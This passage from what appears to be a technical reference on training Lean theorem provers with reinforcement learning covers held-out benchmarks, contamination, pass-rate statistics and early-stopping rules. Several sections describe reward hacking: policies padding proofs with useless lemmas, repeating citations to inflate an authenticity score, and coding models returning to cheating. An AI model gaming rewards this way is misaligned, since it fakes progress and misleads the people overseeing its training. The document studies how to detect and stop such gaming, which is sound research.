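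Two further checks would strengthen the diagnosis. First, the developer reads 50 failed attempts from step 400 that earned high lemma credit and finds that 41 consist mostly of restated assumptions. Second, the developer trains copies of the step-200 checkpoint for another 200 steps. Three copies trained without lemma credit reach pass rates of 12%, 13% and 14%, while three trained with it reach 9%, 10% and 11%. The policy was probably learning something useful until about step 200, and then began gaming the lemma credit at the expense of real proofs. The pass rate in the original log stayed flat throughout, so it did not show this change.

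## How should held-out theorems be chosen and read?

The diagnosis of that invented run relied on testing every checkpoint on the same 500 theorems. If the policy had also been trained on those theorems, its score could have risen because it repeated proofs already rewarded in training. The kernel can't detect this, since a memorized proof is as valid as a new one. A held-out set, which developers never use for training updates, measures whether the policy can prove theorems it wasn't trained on.

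The policy can memorize a theorem's proof only if it sees the theorem more than once. *Rewarding the Unlikely* points out that during the first pass through the training data, every theorem is new when the policy attempts it. In that study's basic run, the policy proved 7,860 of 9,600 training theorems in a single pass, while a copy that received no updates proved 7,707. The extra 153 can't come from recalling earlier attempts at the same theorems. From the second pass onwards, a rising training pass rate could partly reflect memorized proofs.

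Developers should also compute the auxiliary reward on the held-out attempts. Otherwise they would be comparing the reward on one set of theorems with the pass rate on another, and a difference between the theorems can look like divergence.

### The benchmarks in use

Most published provers have scores on the same few benchmarks. For each benchmark, the table compares DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B's score, as listed in *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, with a leading score from 2026. The leading scores come from *Leanstral 1.5* (Mistral AI, 2026) for miniF2F, *daVinci-Prover* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) for ProofNet, the LongCat team for ProverBench, and Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* for PutnamBench.

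| Benchmark | Theorems | Level | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, 32 attempts | A leading score in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F (test half) | 244 | School competitions, up to the International Mathematical Olympiad | 75.6% | 100% (July) |
| ProofNet (test half) | 186 | Undergraduate textbooks | 23.0% | 56.5% (November) |
| ProverBench | 325 | Competitions and textbooks | 49.0% | 70.8% (March) |
| PutnamBench | 672 | Undergraduate competition | 1.4% | 100% (August) |

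The budgets behind the scores in the last column differ enormously, so the scores are not a ranking. Aleph spent an average of $74 per problem and ran Lean up to 37,061 times on one problem. The ProofNet score comes from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a general-purpose model that made eight attempts at each theorem and could revise its proofs using Lean's feedback.

Some benchmark statements are wrong. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) checked all 488 miniF2F problems and found 16 that can't be proved as written, 13 of them in the test half. The highest possible score on the original test statements is therefore 231 out of 244, or 94.7%, so higher scores must come from corrected versions. The LongCat team, for example, used its own model to rewrite official statements that didn't match the original problems. It did this for all its benchmarks, including ProofNet and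 ProverBench.

Other miniF2F statements are too easy. Ospanov and colleagues counted 85 in the test half that omit part of the original problem or simplify it. On a corrected version, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B's score fell from 73.4% to 68.1%. PutnamBench's maintainers have also accepted Logical Intelligence's corrections to 28 problems, and they have added problems since 2024, when the Lean version had 640. Developers should therefore test every checkpoint on the same version of a benchmark.

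### Theorems that are too easy or too hard

A benchmark near its ceiling can hide a decline. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* reached 97.1% on miniF2F in March 2026, leaving seven theorems unproved. Many of the theorems it proved are probably so easy for the model that it could get much worse and still prove them. If a policy proves a theorem in 40% of attempts and that rate halves to 20%, its chance of proving it at least once in 32 attempts falls only from almost 100% to 99.9%. For a theorem it proves in 2% of attempts, the same halving lowers the chance from 47.6% to 27.5%.

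In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, miniF2F did not distinguish a model with 9 billion parameters from one with 35 billion. Both scored 97.1% when they could condense the record of earlier work during long attempts. On FATE-H, a set of 100 graduate-level algebra problems, the same models scored 28% and 42%.

Changes are also hard to see on a benchmark that is too difficult. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B proves about nine PutnamBench problems, so losing a third of them would lower its score by only three. On a larger set, even a low success rate can leave enough proved theorems for such a loss to stand out. *ProofGap* (2026) tested provers on 3,015 complete exercises, and Goedel-Prover-V2-8B proved 4.3% of them, or about 129, with eight attempts at each. *ProofGap* also contains 26,116 single steps taken from written solutions, and the same prover proved 35% of those. Single steps could be a useful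 held-out set for a weak policy that can't yet prove whole theorems.

Difficulty also depends on the token and attempt budget. With eight attempts per problem, Mistral's prover solved 44 PutnamBench problems when each attempt could use 50,000 tokens and 587 when it could use 4 million. Developers can therefore make a nearly solved benchmark harder by allowing fewer tokens or attempts, as long as they keep the limit fixed for the whole run. But a tight token limit favours short proofs, so it would be a poor choice for judging a brevity bonus.

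Another option is to keep only theorems that the initial policy sometimes proves, but this selection can create a false decline in the pass rate. Suppose each of 1,000 theorems has a 20% chance of being proved, and a developer keeps the roughly 200 that the policy proves in one attempt. An unchanged policy will prove only about 40 of these the next time. Developers should select theorems with one batch of attempts and measure the starting pass rate with a fresh batch.

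### Three sets with different purposes

A sensible design has one held-out set that resembles the training theorems, one that is harder or comes from another field, and one that stays unused until the end.

The familiar set gives the steadiest measure of whether training is working. *Rewarding the Unlikely* used 200 theorems held out from the same pool as its training data. Results on miniF2F were inconsistent at the scale of its experiments, probably because miniF2F problems differ from the training theorems and vary widely in difficulty, so most experiments relied on the familiar set. In the largest run, the share of theorems proved within 32 attempts rose from 78.3% to 84.3% on the familiar set but only from 47.1% to 48.8% on miniF2F. Training might have seemed hardly to work if miniF2F had been the only test, but the familiar set alone would have overstated how far the improvement carried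 over.

A familiar set can also share the training data's flaws. Most of the theorems in that study came from Lean Workbook, a large collection that a program translated from ordinary mathematical language. If such a program often writes contradictory assumptions, a policy can learn to prove theorems by finding the contradiction, since any conclusion follows from one. The kernel accepts these proofs because they are valid, and the habit would also work on held-out theorems from the same source. It would not help on carefully written theorems from elsewhere, so a more distant set is needed to detect it.

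Abstract algebra is a reasonable held-out field for a prover trained on competition problems. *Reap* (2026) reports that a prover with 1.7 billion parameters solved 81.3% of FATE-M, a set of textbook algebra exercises, so FATE-M may be manageable for a small model and FATE-H too hard. A low score in a new field doesn't always mean weak reasoning. When Zhu and colleagues let DeepSeek-V4-Flash search Lean's mathematics library, its score rose from 19% to 29% on FATE-H but only from 90.2% to 91.3% on miniF2F. The model apparently lacked the names of useful lemmas more than the ability to use them.

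Developers need the sealed set because they use the other two to make decisions. When they choose a reward weight or a checkpoint for its high held-out score, they are partly selecting for luck on those particular theorems. The chosen policy's score will therefore tend to be too high, even though the policy never trained on them. *Reap* illustrates a related problem. Its prover solved 79.9% of miniF2F, but counting every problem that at least one checkpoint solved gives 81.1%, which may be higher than any single checkpoint's score.

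ProofBench is a sealed set that Vals AI built with Lean experts. According to Epoch AI, its leaderboard uses 100 private problems at advanced undergraduate and graduate level. With so few problems, a score near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so the set can be used to detect large failures but not small ones.

Developers can also get a sealed set by generating new theorems. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) had a model write Rust solutions to programming problems, translated these into Lean, and generated statements about how the programs behave. Their prover, which solves 669 of the 672 PutnamBench problems, proved 1,054 of 2,000 such statements within 30 minutes each. Developers can make a fresh set whenever they need one. A perfect score may be impossible, though, because the generator also produces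 some statements that are meant to be false.

### Duplicates, paraphrases and contamination

Held-out theorems lose their value if copies appear in the training data. Zhu and colleagues looked for copies by removing comments and proofs from each Lean theorem, standardizing its symbols, hiding its name, and comparing the rest with the benchmarks. Their filters removed about 11 million tokens, or 0.034% of a training corpus of 33.7 billion.

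Exact matching misses theorems that say the same thing differently. The first statement below is the example from the start of this reference, and the second is a paraphrase:

```lean
theorem test (s t : Prop) (hs : s) (ht : t) : s ∧ t ∧ s
theorem reworded (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : p ∧ q ∧ p
```

The second theorem renames the propositions and combines the two assumptions into one, so the texts don't match, but anyone who has proved one can easily prove the other. Developers could catch many such pairs by giving Lean the training theorem as a lemma and checking whether a short automated proof can then prove the held-out theorem. They would also need to check that the same automation fails without the lemma, since otherwise every easy theorem would look like a duplicate.

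Splitting the data by original problem before creating any formal versions is safer. The LongCat team pairs one problem with several formal statements to get more varied proofs. If a random split put some of those statements in training and others in the held-out set, the held-out score would partly measure memorization. Lemmas need the same care, because a lemma from a held-out theorem's proof can give away the main idea.

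A developer who starts from an existing model can't remove what that model has already seen. *PutnamBench* (Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues, 2024) argued that direct contamination was impossible because nobody had written formal proofs of its problems. Tsoukalas (2024) told Lean's online community that the team planned not to release any. This protection has weakened now that provers have solved the whole benchmark, because proofs posted online can end up in training data. The validation half of miniF2F is an even less reliable held-out set because some developers train on it, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* did.

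Contamination from before the run mostly affects the starting score, so it matters less for a training curve than for a leaderboard. It can still hide a decline, because memorized theorems stay easy. It can also look like better proving if training makes the policy produce memorized proofs more often.

Renaming definitions, axioms and theorems is one way to test how much a model relies on familiar text. *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers* (Li, 2026) applies this test to 68 theorems from the Natural Number Game, a Lean tutorial that builds arithmetic from basic axioms. Li replaced characters in the names at random, from about 2% of characters at the lowest level to complete scrambling at the highest, without changing the logic. Five models attempted each theorem five times at every level, without the library or powerful automated tactics.

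GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 proved significantly fewer theorems when the names were scrambled. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 (*p* = 0.086) and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 showed no significant loss of accuracy, but all five models took longer. This is mildly reassuring about specialized provers, though 68 theorems are too few to rule out a modest loss. Li notes that a model might recognize ordinary arithmetic under the strange names, although none mentioned doing so.

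A prover developer could adapt this test by renaming the variables and assumptions in the training theorems but keeping the library's names. If the pass rate on the renamed copies falls further behind the pass rate on the originals as training continues, the policy is probably memorizing. If both rates rise together, memorized wording is a less likely explanation for the improvement, though the policy could still be reusing a memorized argument.

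### How large a change is real?

If a policy proves 60% of 244 theorems, the standard error is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 244) = 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 54% to 66%. The difference between two policies tested on separate sets of this size has a standard error of 4.4 points, which is too large to reliably detect most of the changes developers care about.

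Testing both checkpoints on the same theorems is much more precise, because hard theorems are hard for both. Suppose the later checkpoint proves 10 of the 244 theorems that the earlier one didn't, but fails on 16 that the earlier one proved. The score has dropped by 6/244, or 2.5 points. The other 218 theorems gave the same result both times, so they don't help determine the direction of the change. If the policy hadn't really changed, each of the 26 would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss. A split at least this uneven, in either direction, would then have a probability of about 0.33, so the drop could easily be chance.

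The standard error of the paired difference is about 2.1 points, less than half the standard error for separate sets. With 26 changed theorems, the two-sided *p*-value would fall below 0.05 only if there were at least 19 losses and at most 7 gains, a drop of at least 4.9 points. If the same share of theorems changed, a developer would need about 1,400 theorems to have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of 2.5 points, which is roughly as many as the four benchmarks in the table contain together.

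More attempts per theorem can partly make up for having fewer theorems. If the 26 changes came from single attempts and were all luck, then averaging 16 attempts at each theorem would cut the standard error from 2.1 points to about 0.5. The developer can then compute the change in pass rate for each theorem, *d*, and use

standard error = std(*d*) / √(number of theorems)

This formula accounts for luck in the attempts and for real differences between theorems. Extra attempts at each theorem reduce only the effect of luck. If a bonus helps with algebra and harms geometry, a developer needs more theorems to learn its average effect.

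Published error bars often cover only the variation between repeated trials on the same theorems. *Rewarding the Unlikely* reports 48.8% on 244 miniF2F theorems, with a margin of 0.7 points for this variation. The standard error for predicting the score on other theorems of the same kind is about 3.2 points.

Frequent testing also causes false alarms. If a developer compares 20 later checkpoints with the first and treats any *p*-value below 0.05 as a real change, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 64%. A drop that persists over several checkpoints, or reappears with fresh attempts, is more convincing than a single low score.

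### When pass@1 rises and pass@k does not

Training on verified success alone can make a policy more reliable without letting it prove more theorems. The clearest evidence from provers is in *Rewarding the Unlikely*. The researchers trained an early DeepSeek prover with GRPO and no auxiliary reward, then made up to 512 attempts at each of 200 held-out theorems. The trained policy did clearly better than the original model with 1 to 16 attempts per theorem, but it proved fewer theorems with many more attempts.

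Part of the reason is that to raise pass@k, training has to make rare proofs more likely, especially those with a chance of around 1 in *k*. Suppose that training, limited by GRPO's clipping, multiplies every theorem's chance of success by 1.2. A theorem that the policy proves half the time goes from 50% to 60%, which raises pass@1 by 10 points but doesn't change pass@512, because 512 attempts would have proved it anyway. For a theorem with a 1 in 512 chance, pass@1 hardly changes, while pass@512 rises from 63% to 70%.

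GRPO mostly failed to do this. The researchers ranked the correct proofs in each group by how likely the original model was to write them, then checked which had become more likely after training. The common proofs usually became more likely, but the rarest almost never did. The number of different proofs per step also fell during training. Nothing in GRPO's formula favours common proofs, so the researchers suspect the optimizer causes the bias.

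Yue and colleagues (2025) similarly argued that reinforcement learning mainly concentrates a model's answers around correct ones it could already produce. The drop in pass@32 that Milikic and colleagues saw with Lean's verdicts alone looks like a milder case of this. If pass@128 falls from 80% to 77% in a run trained only on verified success, and to 76% in a matched run with a format bonus, the bonus accounts for at most one of the four points lost in the second run.

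The loss may appear only on theorems harder than the training ones. In a toy problem, a small network chooses among 128 actions, and a threshold decides which of them succeed. At the threshold used in training, GRPO improved results for every number of attempts. At stricter thresholds, success within 32 attempts fell as training continued. A harder held-out set with many attempts per theorem is therefore the best place to look for narrowing, and it need not be tested at every checkpoint.

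Changing the reward can counteract the narrowing. The researchers reduced the reward for a correct proof by up to 25% if the policy was already likely to write it, and kept the reward for failed attempts at zero. They combined this with a stronger KL penalty, which on its own prevented the drop in theorems proved with many attempts but barely improved on the original model. With both changes, the policy proved clearly more theorems with many attempts and slightly fewer with only one or two. A developer who tracked only pass@1 would have judged this reward mildly harmful.

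## When should training stop, or the auxiliary reward be cut?

Developers can use held-out pass rates to detect when more training is doing harm. The usual response is early stopping, which means ending the run when the pass rate declines and keeping the best checkpoint. The pass rate then influences which policy the developer keeps, but no training update uses it.

Using held-out theorems to decide when to stop training leaves much less room for overfitting than adding them to the reward. A prover's reward already includes verified success, but if it included success on the held-out theorems, the policy would train on them and could memorize their proofs or exploit flaws in their statements. A stopping rule only chooses among policies trained without them. Choosing one of 20 checkpoints uses at most log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits, of information from the held-out results, while training on the theorems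 would use thousands of graded attempts at every step.

### Stopping without seeing the true reward

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) gives a method for deciding when to stop training if only the proxy reward is visible. The method applies to environments with a finite number of states (situations) and actions. It represents a policy by its occupancy measure, which lists how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The policy's expected reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action.

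The possible lists form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction in that space. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90° apart, both rise while training moves through the inside of the solid in the proxy's direction. When the path reaches a face, it turns to follow that face. Each further face turns the path further from the proxy's direction, and eventually the path may point away from the true reward. If that happens, the true reward falls from then on while the proxy keeps rising.

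The developer has to supply θ, an upper bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. If the path has turned by an angle α from the proxy's direction and α + θ exceeds 90°, at least one true reward within the bound would fall. Training should therefore stop when

(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the proxy's vector)

The left side equals cos α times the same length, and all the angles and lengths are those within the space of the polytope. (The paper's pseudocode prints this inequality the wrong way round and would stop before the first move.)

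If θ = 30°, then sin θ = 0.5, and training should stop once the proxy rises less than half as fast per unit of distance as it did at the start. When the path is 50° from the proxy's direction, the proxy still rises at 0.64 times its initial rate, so training continues. At 70° the rate is 0.34 times the initial one, so training stops. If the true reward's direction is 30° from the proxy's on the side away from the path, it is 100° from the path, and further training would lower the true reward by 0.17 per unit of distance, taking its vector's length as 1. If it is 30° from the proxy's on the side nearer the path, it is only 40° from the path, and further training would raise the true reward by 0.77 per unit of distance. The rule can't distinguish these cases, so training stops in both, which avoids the loss in the first but also forgoes the gain in the second.

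As long as θ is an upper bound, the true reward never falls before the stopping point. In tests on small simulated environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of runs without the rule and in none with it. But stopping early lost 10% to 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the environment. The median loss was about 0.1% in randomly generated environments and over 40% in a grid with a cliff edge. If θ is too small, the policy can do as badly as it would have without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend the method mainly where avoiding a decline matters more than performance.

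### Why the geometric rule does not fit a prover

For a language model, the state is the text written so far. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10²³⁴⁹ possible texts of 500 tokens. That is too many to list the occupancy measure, and estimates from samples would be noisy. No one knows a bound on the angle between, for example, a format bonus and verified success. The angle also gives equal weight to every state and action, including texts that no prover would write, so two rewards could have a small angle between them and still differ on the proofs that matter.

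The more basic reason is that prover developers can see the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues suggest using true evaluations to estimate θ where they are available, but a developer with a kernel verdict on every attempt can plot the pass rate instead. Their appendix has a more useful idea for provers that train against a learned evaluator, which is to refine the proxy with a resource-intensive true evaluation whenever the stopping condition is met, then continue training. Regular retraining on Lean's verdicts might have helped Milikic and colleagues' evaluators, which accepted more and more invalid proofs as training went on.

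Later work replaces the angle with a correlation. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) measures how well the proxy tracks the true reward in the situations that a reference policy visits, then penalizes the trained policy for moving its occupancy measure away from the reference policy's. It tested this on chat training as well as on simulated environments, but found the penalty harder to implement than the usual one on the policy's choices. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead train the policy for the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation *r* with the proxy. They prove that

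gain in true reward ≥ *r p* − √(1 − *r*²) × √(χ² − *p*²)

Here *p* is the gain in proxy reward, and χ² measures how far the occupancy measure has moved. Gains in both proxy and true reward are in standard deviations under the reference policy. With *r* = 0.8, *p* = 1 and χ² = 2, the true reward must rise by at least 0.2. If χ² is 4 instead, the lower bound falls to −0.24, so the true reward may not improve.

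A prover would probably exceed such limits quickly. If a whole proof attempt counts as one action, and half of the trained policy's attempts are texts it writes 100 times as often as the initial policy did, then χ² is at least 49. With *r* = 0.8, the proxy would then have to rise by 4.2 standard deviations before the bound became positive. A format bonus that half of the initial attempts earn can rise by at most one standard deviation.

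### Stopping when test scores fall

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a much simpler rule for companies that train many customers' models on shared hardware. Its scheduler tests each model at regular intervals. If the score of a chat model trained on a learned reward falls on two tests in a row, the scheduler ends the job, frees its processors and keeps the best checkpoint. The rule uses neither the training loss nor the proxy reward.

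All the evidence comes from a simulator with invented training curves. In the main experiment, four-fifths of the 200 jobs trained on a learned reward. In 60% of those, the test score peaked 55% to 75% of the way through training and then fell, as in Gao and colleagues' curves. In the rest, it rose throughout apart from noise.

| Stopping rule | Declining runs stopped | Healthy runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
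| Two falls in test score | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Training loss levels off | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Fixed point in every run | 100% | 64.5% |

When the first rule stopped a run, it was right 98.3% of the time. It reduced the average time to complete a job by 9%. Testing after every 5% of a run, rather than every 15%, raised the share of planned computing time saved from 9.9% to 24.1%. Testing after every 30% saved less than 1%. Requiring four falls in a row almost disabled the rule, partly because a run tested every 15% has only about six tests.

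These error rates would not carry over to a prover whose pass rate has levelled off. Three independent readings from a flat curve have a one-in-six chance of being in falling order. The chance of at least one such sequence is about 52% over six readings and about 97% over 20. The simulator's healthy runs rarely triggered the rule because they never levelled off completely. When the standard deviation of the noise rose to 0.12 on the test score's scale, the rule stopped 14% of healthy simulated runs and missed 30% of declining ones. Zhang and colleagues say the main test still missing is a replay of real training runs.

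Some evidence comes from real training. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) stopped a chat model's training when a detector indicated reward hacking. With GPT-4 as judge, the resulting model did better than both a model trained without stopping and one trained with a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues had found such a penalty roughly equivalent to early stopping, so the detector's timing may explain the difference.

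### A rule for provers

A prover developer can improve on two falls in a row by comparing each checkpoint with the best one so far, ignoring small drops, and checking that the auxiliary reward has risen. The following rule is a new construction that nobody appears to have tested:

```
best ← initial checkpoint
P_best, A_best ← its pass rate and auxiliary reward
count ← 0

every n training steps:
    save a checkpoint
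    P ← audited pass rate on the held-out theorems
    A ← mean auxiliary reward on the same attempts

    if P > P_best:
        best, P_best, A_best ← this checkpoint, P, A
        count ← 0
    else if P ≤ P_best − margin and A > A_best:
        count ← count + 1
    else:
        count ← 0

    if count = k:
        retest best and this checkpoint with fresh attempts
        if this checkpoint is still clearly worse:
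            restore best
            stop training or change the reward
        else:
            best ← whichever did better in the retest
            P_best, A_best ← its new scores
            count ← 0
```

The held-out theorems, time limit and Lean version stay the same throughout. The condition on auxiliary reward separates likely overoptimization from other failures. If auxiliary reward and kernel-verified success both fall, the optimizer is a more likely cause than the auxiliary reward, and the developer needs a separate alarm for that case.

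This example applies the rule to three invented runs. Each checkpoint attempts 400 theorems once each, so chance moves the pass rate by about 2 points. The margin is 3 points, *k* is 3, and the auxiliary reward rises at every test. The count is in brackets.

| Step | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 21% | 20% |
| 100 | 24% | 22% | 25% |
| 200 | 28% | 29% | 30% |
| 300 | 31% | 25% (1) | 29% |
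| 400 | 29% | 26% (2) | 27% (1) |
| 500 | 27% (1) | 26% (3) | 26% (2) |
| 600 | 26% (2) | | 28% |
| 700 | 23% (3) | | 25% (1) |
| 800 | | | 24% (2) |
| 900 | | | 23% (3) |

Run A goes as intended. The alarm comes at step 700, the retest confirms the decline, and the developer returns to the checkpoint from step 300. The delay wastes 400 steps of computing but does no lasting damage, because that checkpoint still exists.

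The apparent decline in Run B is a false alarm. The policy's true pass rate rose from 25% at step 200 to 27% at step 500, but a lucky reading of 29% made the later checkpoints look worse. Without the retest, the developer would have discarded a real gain of 2 points. Eight fresh attempts per theorem reduce the standard error of the difference to about 1 point, enough to make a real decline look unlikely.

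Run C stops late. Its true pass rate fell by one percentage point every 100 steps after step 200, and the rule would have triggered the alarm at step 600 if the measured rate had matched the true rate of 26%. The measured rate was 28% by chance, which reset the count and delayed the alarm by another 300 steps. Reducing the count by one instead of resetting it would shorten such delays but cause more false alarms.

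The rule also misses runs in which the pass rate never falls. In *Better Call Reward*, the proxy climbed from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero, so there was no decline to trigger the rule. If the pass rate reaches no new best over several tests while the auxiliary reward keeps rising, the developer should examine the failed attempts before deciding whether to stop.

The interval between tests matters too. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), a language model's proxy reward reached about 0.9 within roughly 50 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning. Its true reward peaked at 0.505, then fell to 0.190 by the end of the first pass through the data and to zero by the end of the second. A developer who saved a checkpoint only every 100 steps could have missed the peak. Frequent checkpoints are worth saving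 even if most of them are never fully tested.

A stopping point that works for one run may not work for the next. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) trained agents that learn a model of their environment, and five of eight runs with identical code collapsed. One seed led to collapse on one type of graphics card but not on another. Validation loss kept improving through the collapses, so it would have been a poor basis for choosing a checkpoint.

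### The best checkpoint looks too good

The lucky reading in Run B is selection bias. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good, and each measured pass rate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of 20 such errors averages 1.87 standard deviations, so the top-scoring checkpoint appears about 3.7 points better than it is. The bias is 2.3 points with five checkpoints and 5.0 with 100.

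This bias affects the stopping rule as well as the final score. If the best reading is 3.7 points too high, an equally good later checkpoint has a 64% chance of scoring at least 3 points below that reading. There is a 26% chance that three in a row will do so, so the rule needs the retest even when the margin looks large. Real checkpoints usually differ in quality, and they share some errors because they are tested on the same theorems, so the bias is often smaller than in this example.

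Fresh attempts on the same theorems correct for lucky attempts, but not for theorems that happen to favor the chosen checkpoint, so the final score should come from the sealed set. Testing all 20 checkpoints on the sealed set and reporting the highest score would bring the bias back. *Reap* followed this principle by testing on public benchmarks that it never used for training or for choosing a model.

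### Stop, reweight or continue without the bonus

Once the developer has restored the best checkpoint, ending the run is the safest choice, but it gives up any further improvement the policy could make by training on verified success. The developer could instead resume with a lower weight on the bonus, but under standard GRPO this has no effect in groups without a proof, so they would also have to drop those groups or change the normalization.

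Continuing training on verified success alone removes the incentive completely. The best test of this approach comes from legal reasoning. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) separates primary rewards, which match the final evaluation, from six auxiliary ones, such as correct format and authentic citations. Its method uses one auxiliary reward at a time. When the best development-set score has improved too little over several tests (four in the plotted run), the method drops that reward and restores the best checkpoint, including the optimizer state. It then tries the next auxiliary reward, and after the last one it trains on the primary rewards alone.

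| Training | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.7667 |
| All rewards throughout | 0.7671 |
| Primary rewards only | 0.7684 |
| Auxiliary rewards dropped, no rollback | 0.7718 |
| Auxiliary rewards dropped, with rollback | 0.7786 |

Keeping every auxiliary reward throughout training was slightly worse than using none, while temporary rewards with rollback did best. The differences are small. In a separate experiment, five runs that used the same six rewards in different orders differed by up to 0.0064 in score, almost as much as the 0.0068 gained from rollback. The full method's 0.0102 advantage over primary rewards alone is somewhat more convincing.

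In a second experiment, one auxiliary reward was the share of an answer's legal citations that were authentic. An answer with one real and one invented citation scores 0.5, but citing the real one nine times raises the score to 0.9. When this reward stayed on throughout training, it rose from 0.542 to 0.934, and the average answer went from 3.2 citations to 12.5. The score for applying the law correctly barely moved, from 0.667 to 0.669. When Hu and colleagues instead dropped the reward after progress stalled, answers averaged 4.3 citations and the law score reached 0.681. A prover rewarded for the share of its lemmas that Lean accepts could raise its reward the same way, by repeating an easy lemma.

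Dropping a useful bonus can reduce the number of problems a prover solves. Kim and Yun's STP-Lean prover solved a few more miniF2F problems with the combined reward than with the verdict alone. The loss is probably largest when proofs are rare, because most groups would then produce no update without the bonus.

*ANCORA* (2026), which trains a model partly on problems the model writes, deals with this by first fine-tuning the model on verified demonstrations, so that most groups contain a valid attempt. It then uses a reward of 0 or 1, since graded partial scores had harmed training. Before removing the bonus, a prover developer could similarly fine-tune on verified proofs, make more attempts per theorem, or choose easier theorems.

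If most groups already contain a proof, the most sensible default is to continue from the best checkpoint without the bonus. If few do, training may still need the bonus, but with a different normalization or a redesigned rule. Short runs from the same checkpoint can show which option works best for a particular prover without using much compute.

### The case against early stopping

A strict stopping rule can protect a prover from gaming, but it can also end a run before the model starts to learn. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, a coding model spent about 450 steps with almost no complete solutions before it began to learn. A rule that tested the model every 50 steps and ended training after four tests without improvement would have stopped it at step 200. The rule for provers above would not have stopped it, because a pass rate near zero can't fall by 3 points. For the same reason, that rule doesn't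 protect against gaming on very hard theorems. A developer could add easier held-out theorems, on which a decline would be visible.

Theory gives some support for treating a sustained decline as final. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under general conditions, the true reward has at most one peak or trough as optimization of the proxy gets stronger, so once it has risen and started to fall, it will not recover. But the theorem covers distributions controlled by a single setting, such as how strongly a model's answers favour a high proxy score, whereas reinforcement learning changes many parameters at once, and developers may also change the data or the search during training.

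*Reap* shows that a change of method can restart a prover's progress. Its prover's gains levelled off in the third and fourth stages of reinforcement learning and resumed in the fifth, after the developers switched to eight attempts per theorem and 8,192 search simulations, up from 512 in the first stage. This is a reason not to abandon a prover when it plateaus, though it doesn't suggest that waiting alone would have helped.

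Early stopping can also come too late, after the policy has learned to game the reward. Suppose a policy's pass rate peaks at 31%, and by then it already pads 10% of its attempts with useless lemmas. Returning to that checkpoint also restores the padding. According to *SimHack* (2026), reinforcement learning can discover rare hacks and rapidly amplify them, so resuming with the same bonus would probably repeat the decline in pass rate. In its coding experiments, hacking did not necessarily take over earlier when it started at a higher rate, so a low rate at the restored checkpoint is only limited reassurance.

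Removing the bonus may suppress the habit without erasing it. Beigi and colleagues' coding model soon went back to cheating once the flawed reward returned. Before resuming training, a developer should count how often the suspicious habits appear at the best checkpoint and at earlier ones. If a checkpoint 100 steps earlier proves nearly as many theorems with far less padding, it is probably the better place to restart.
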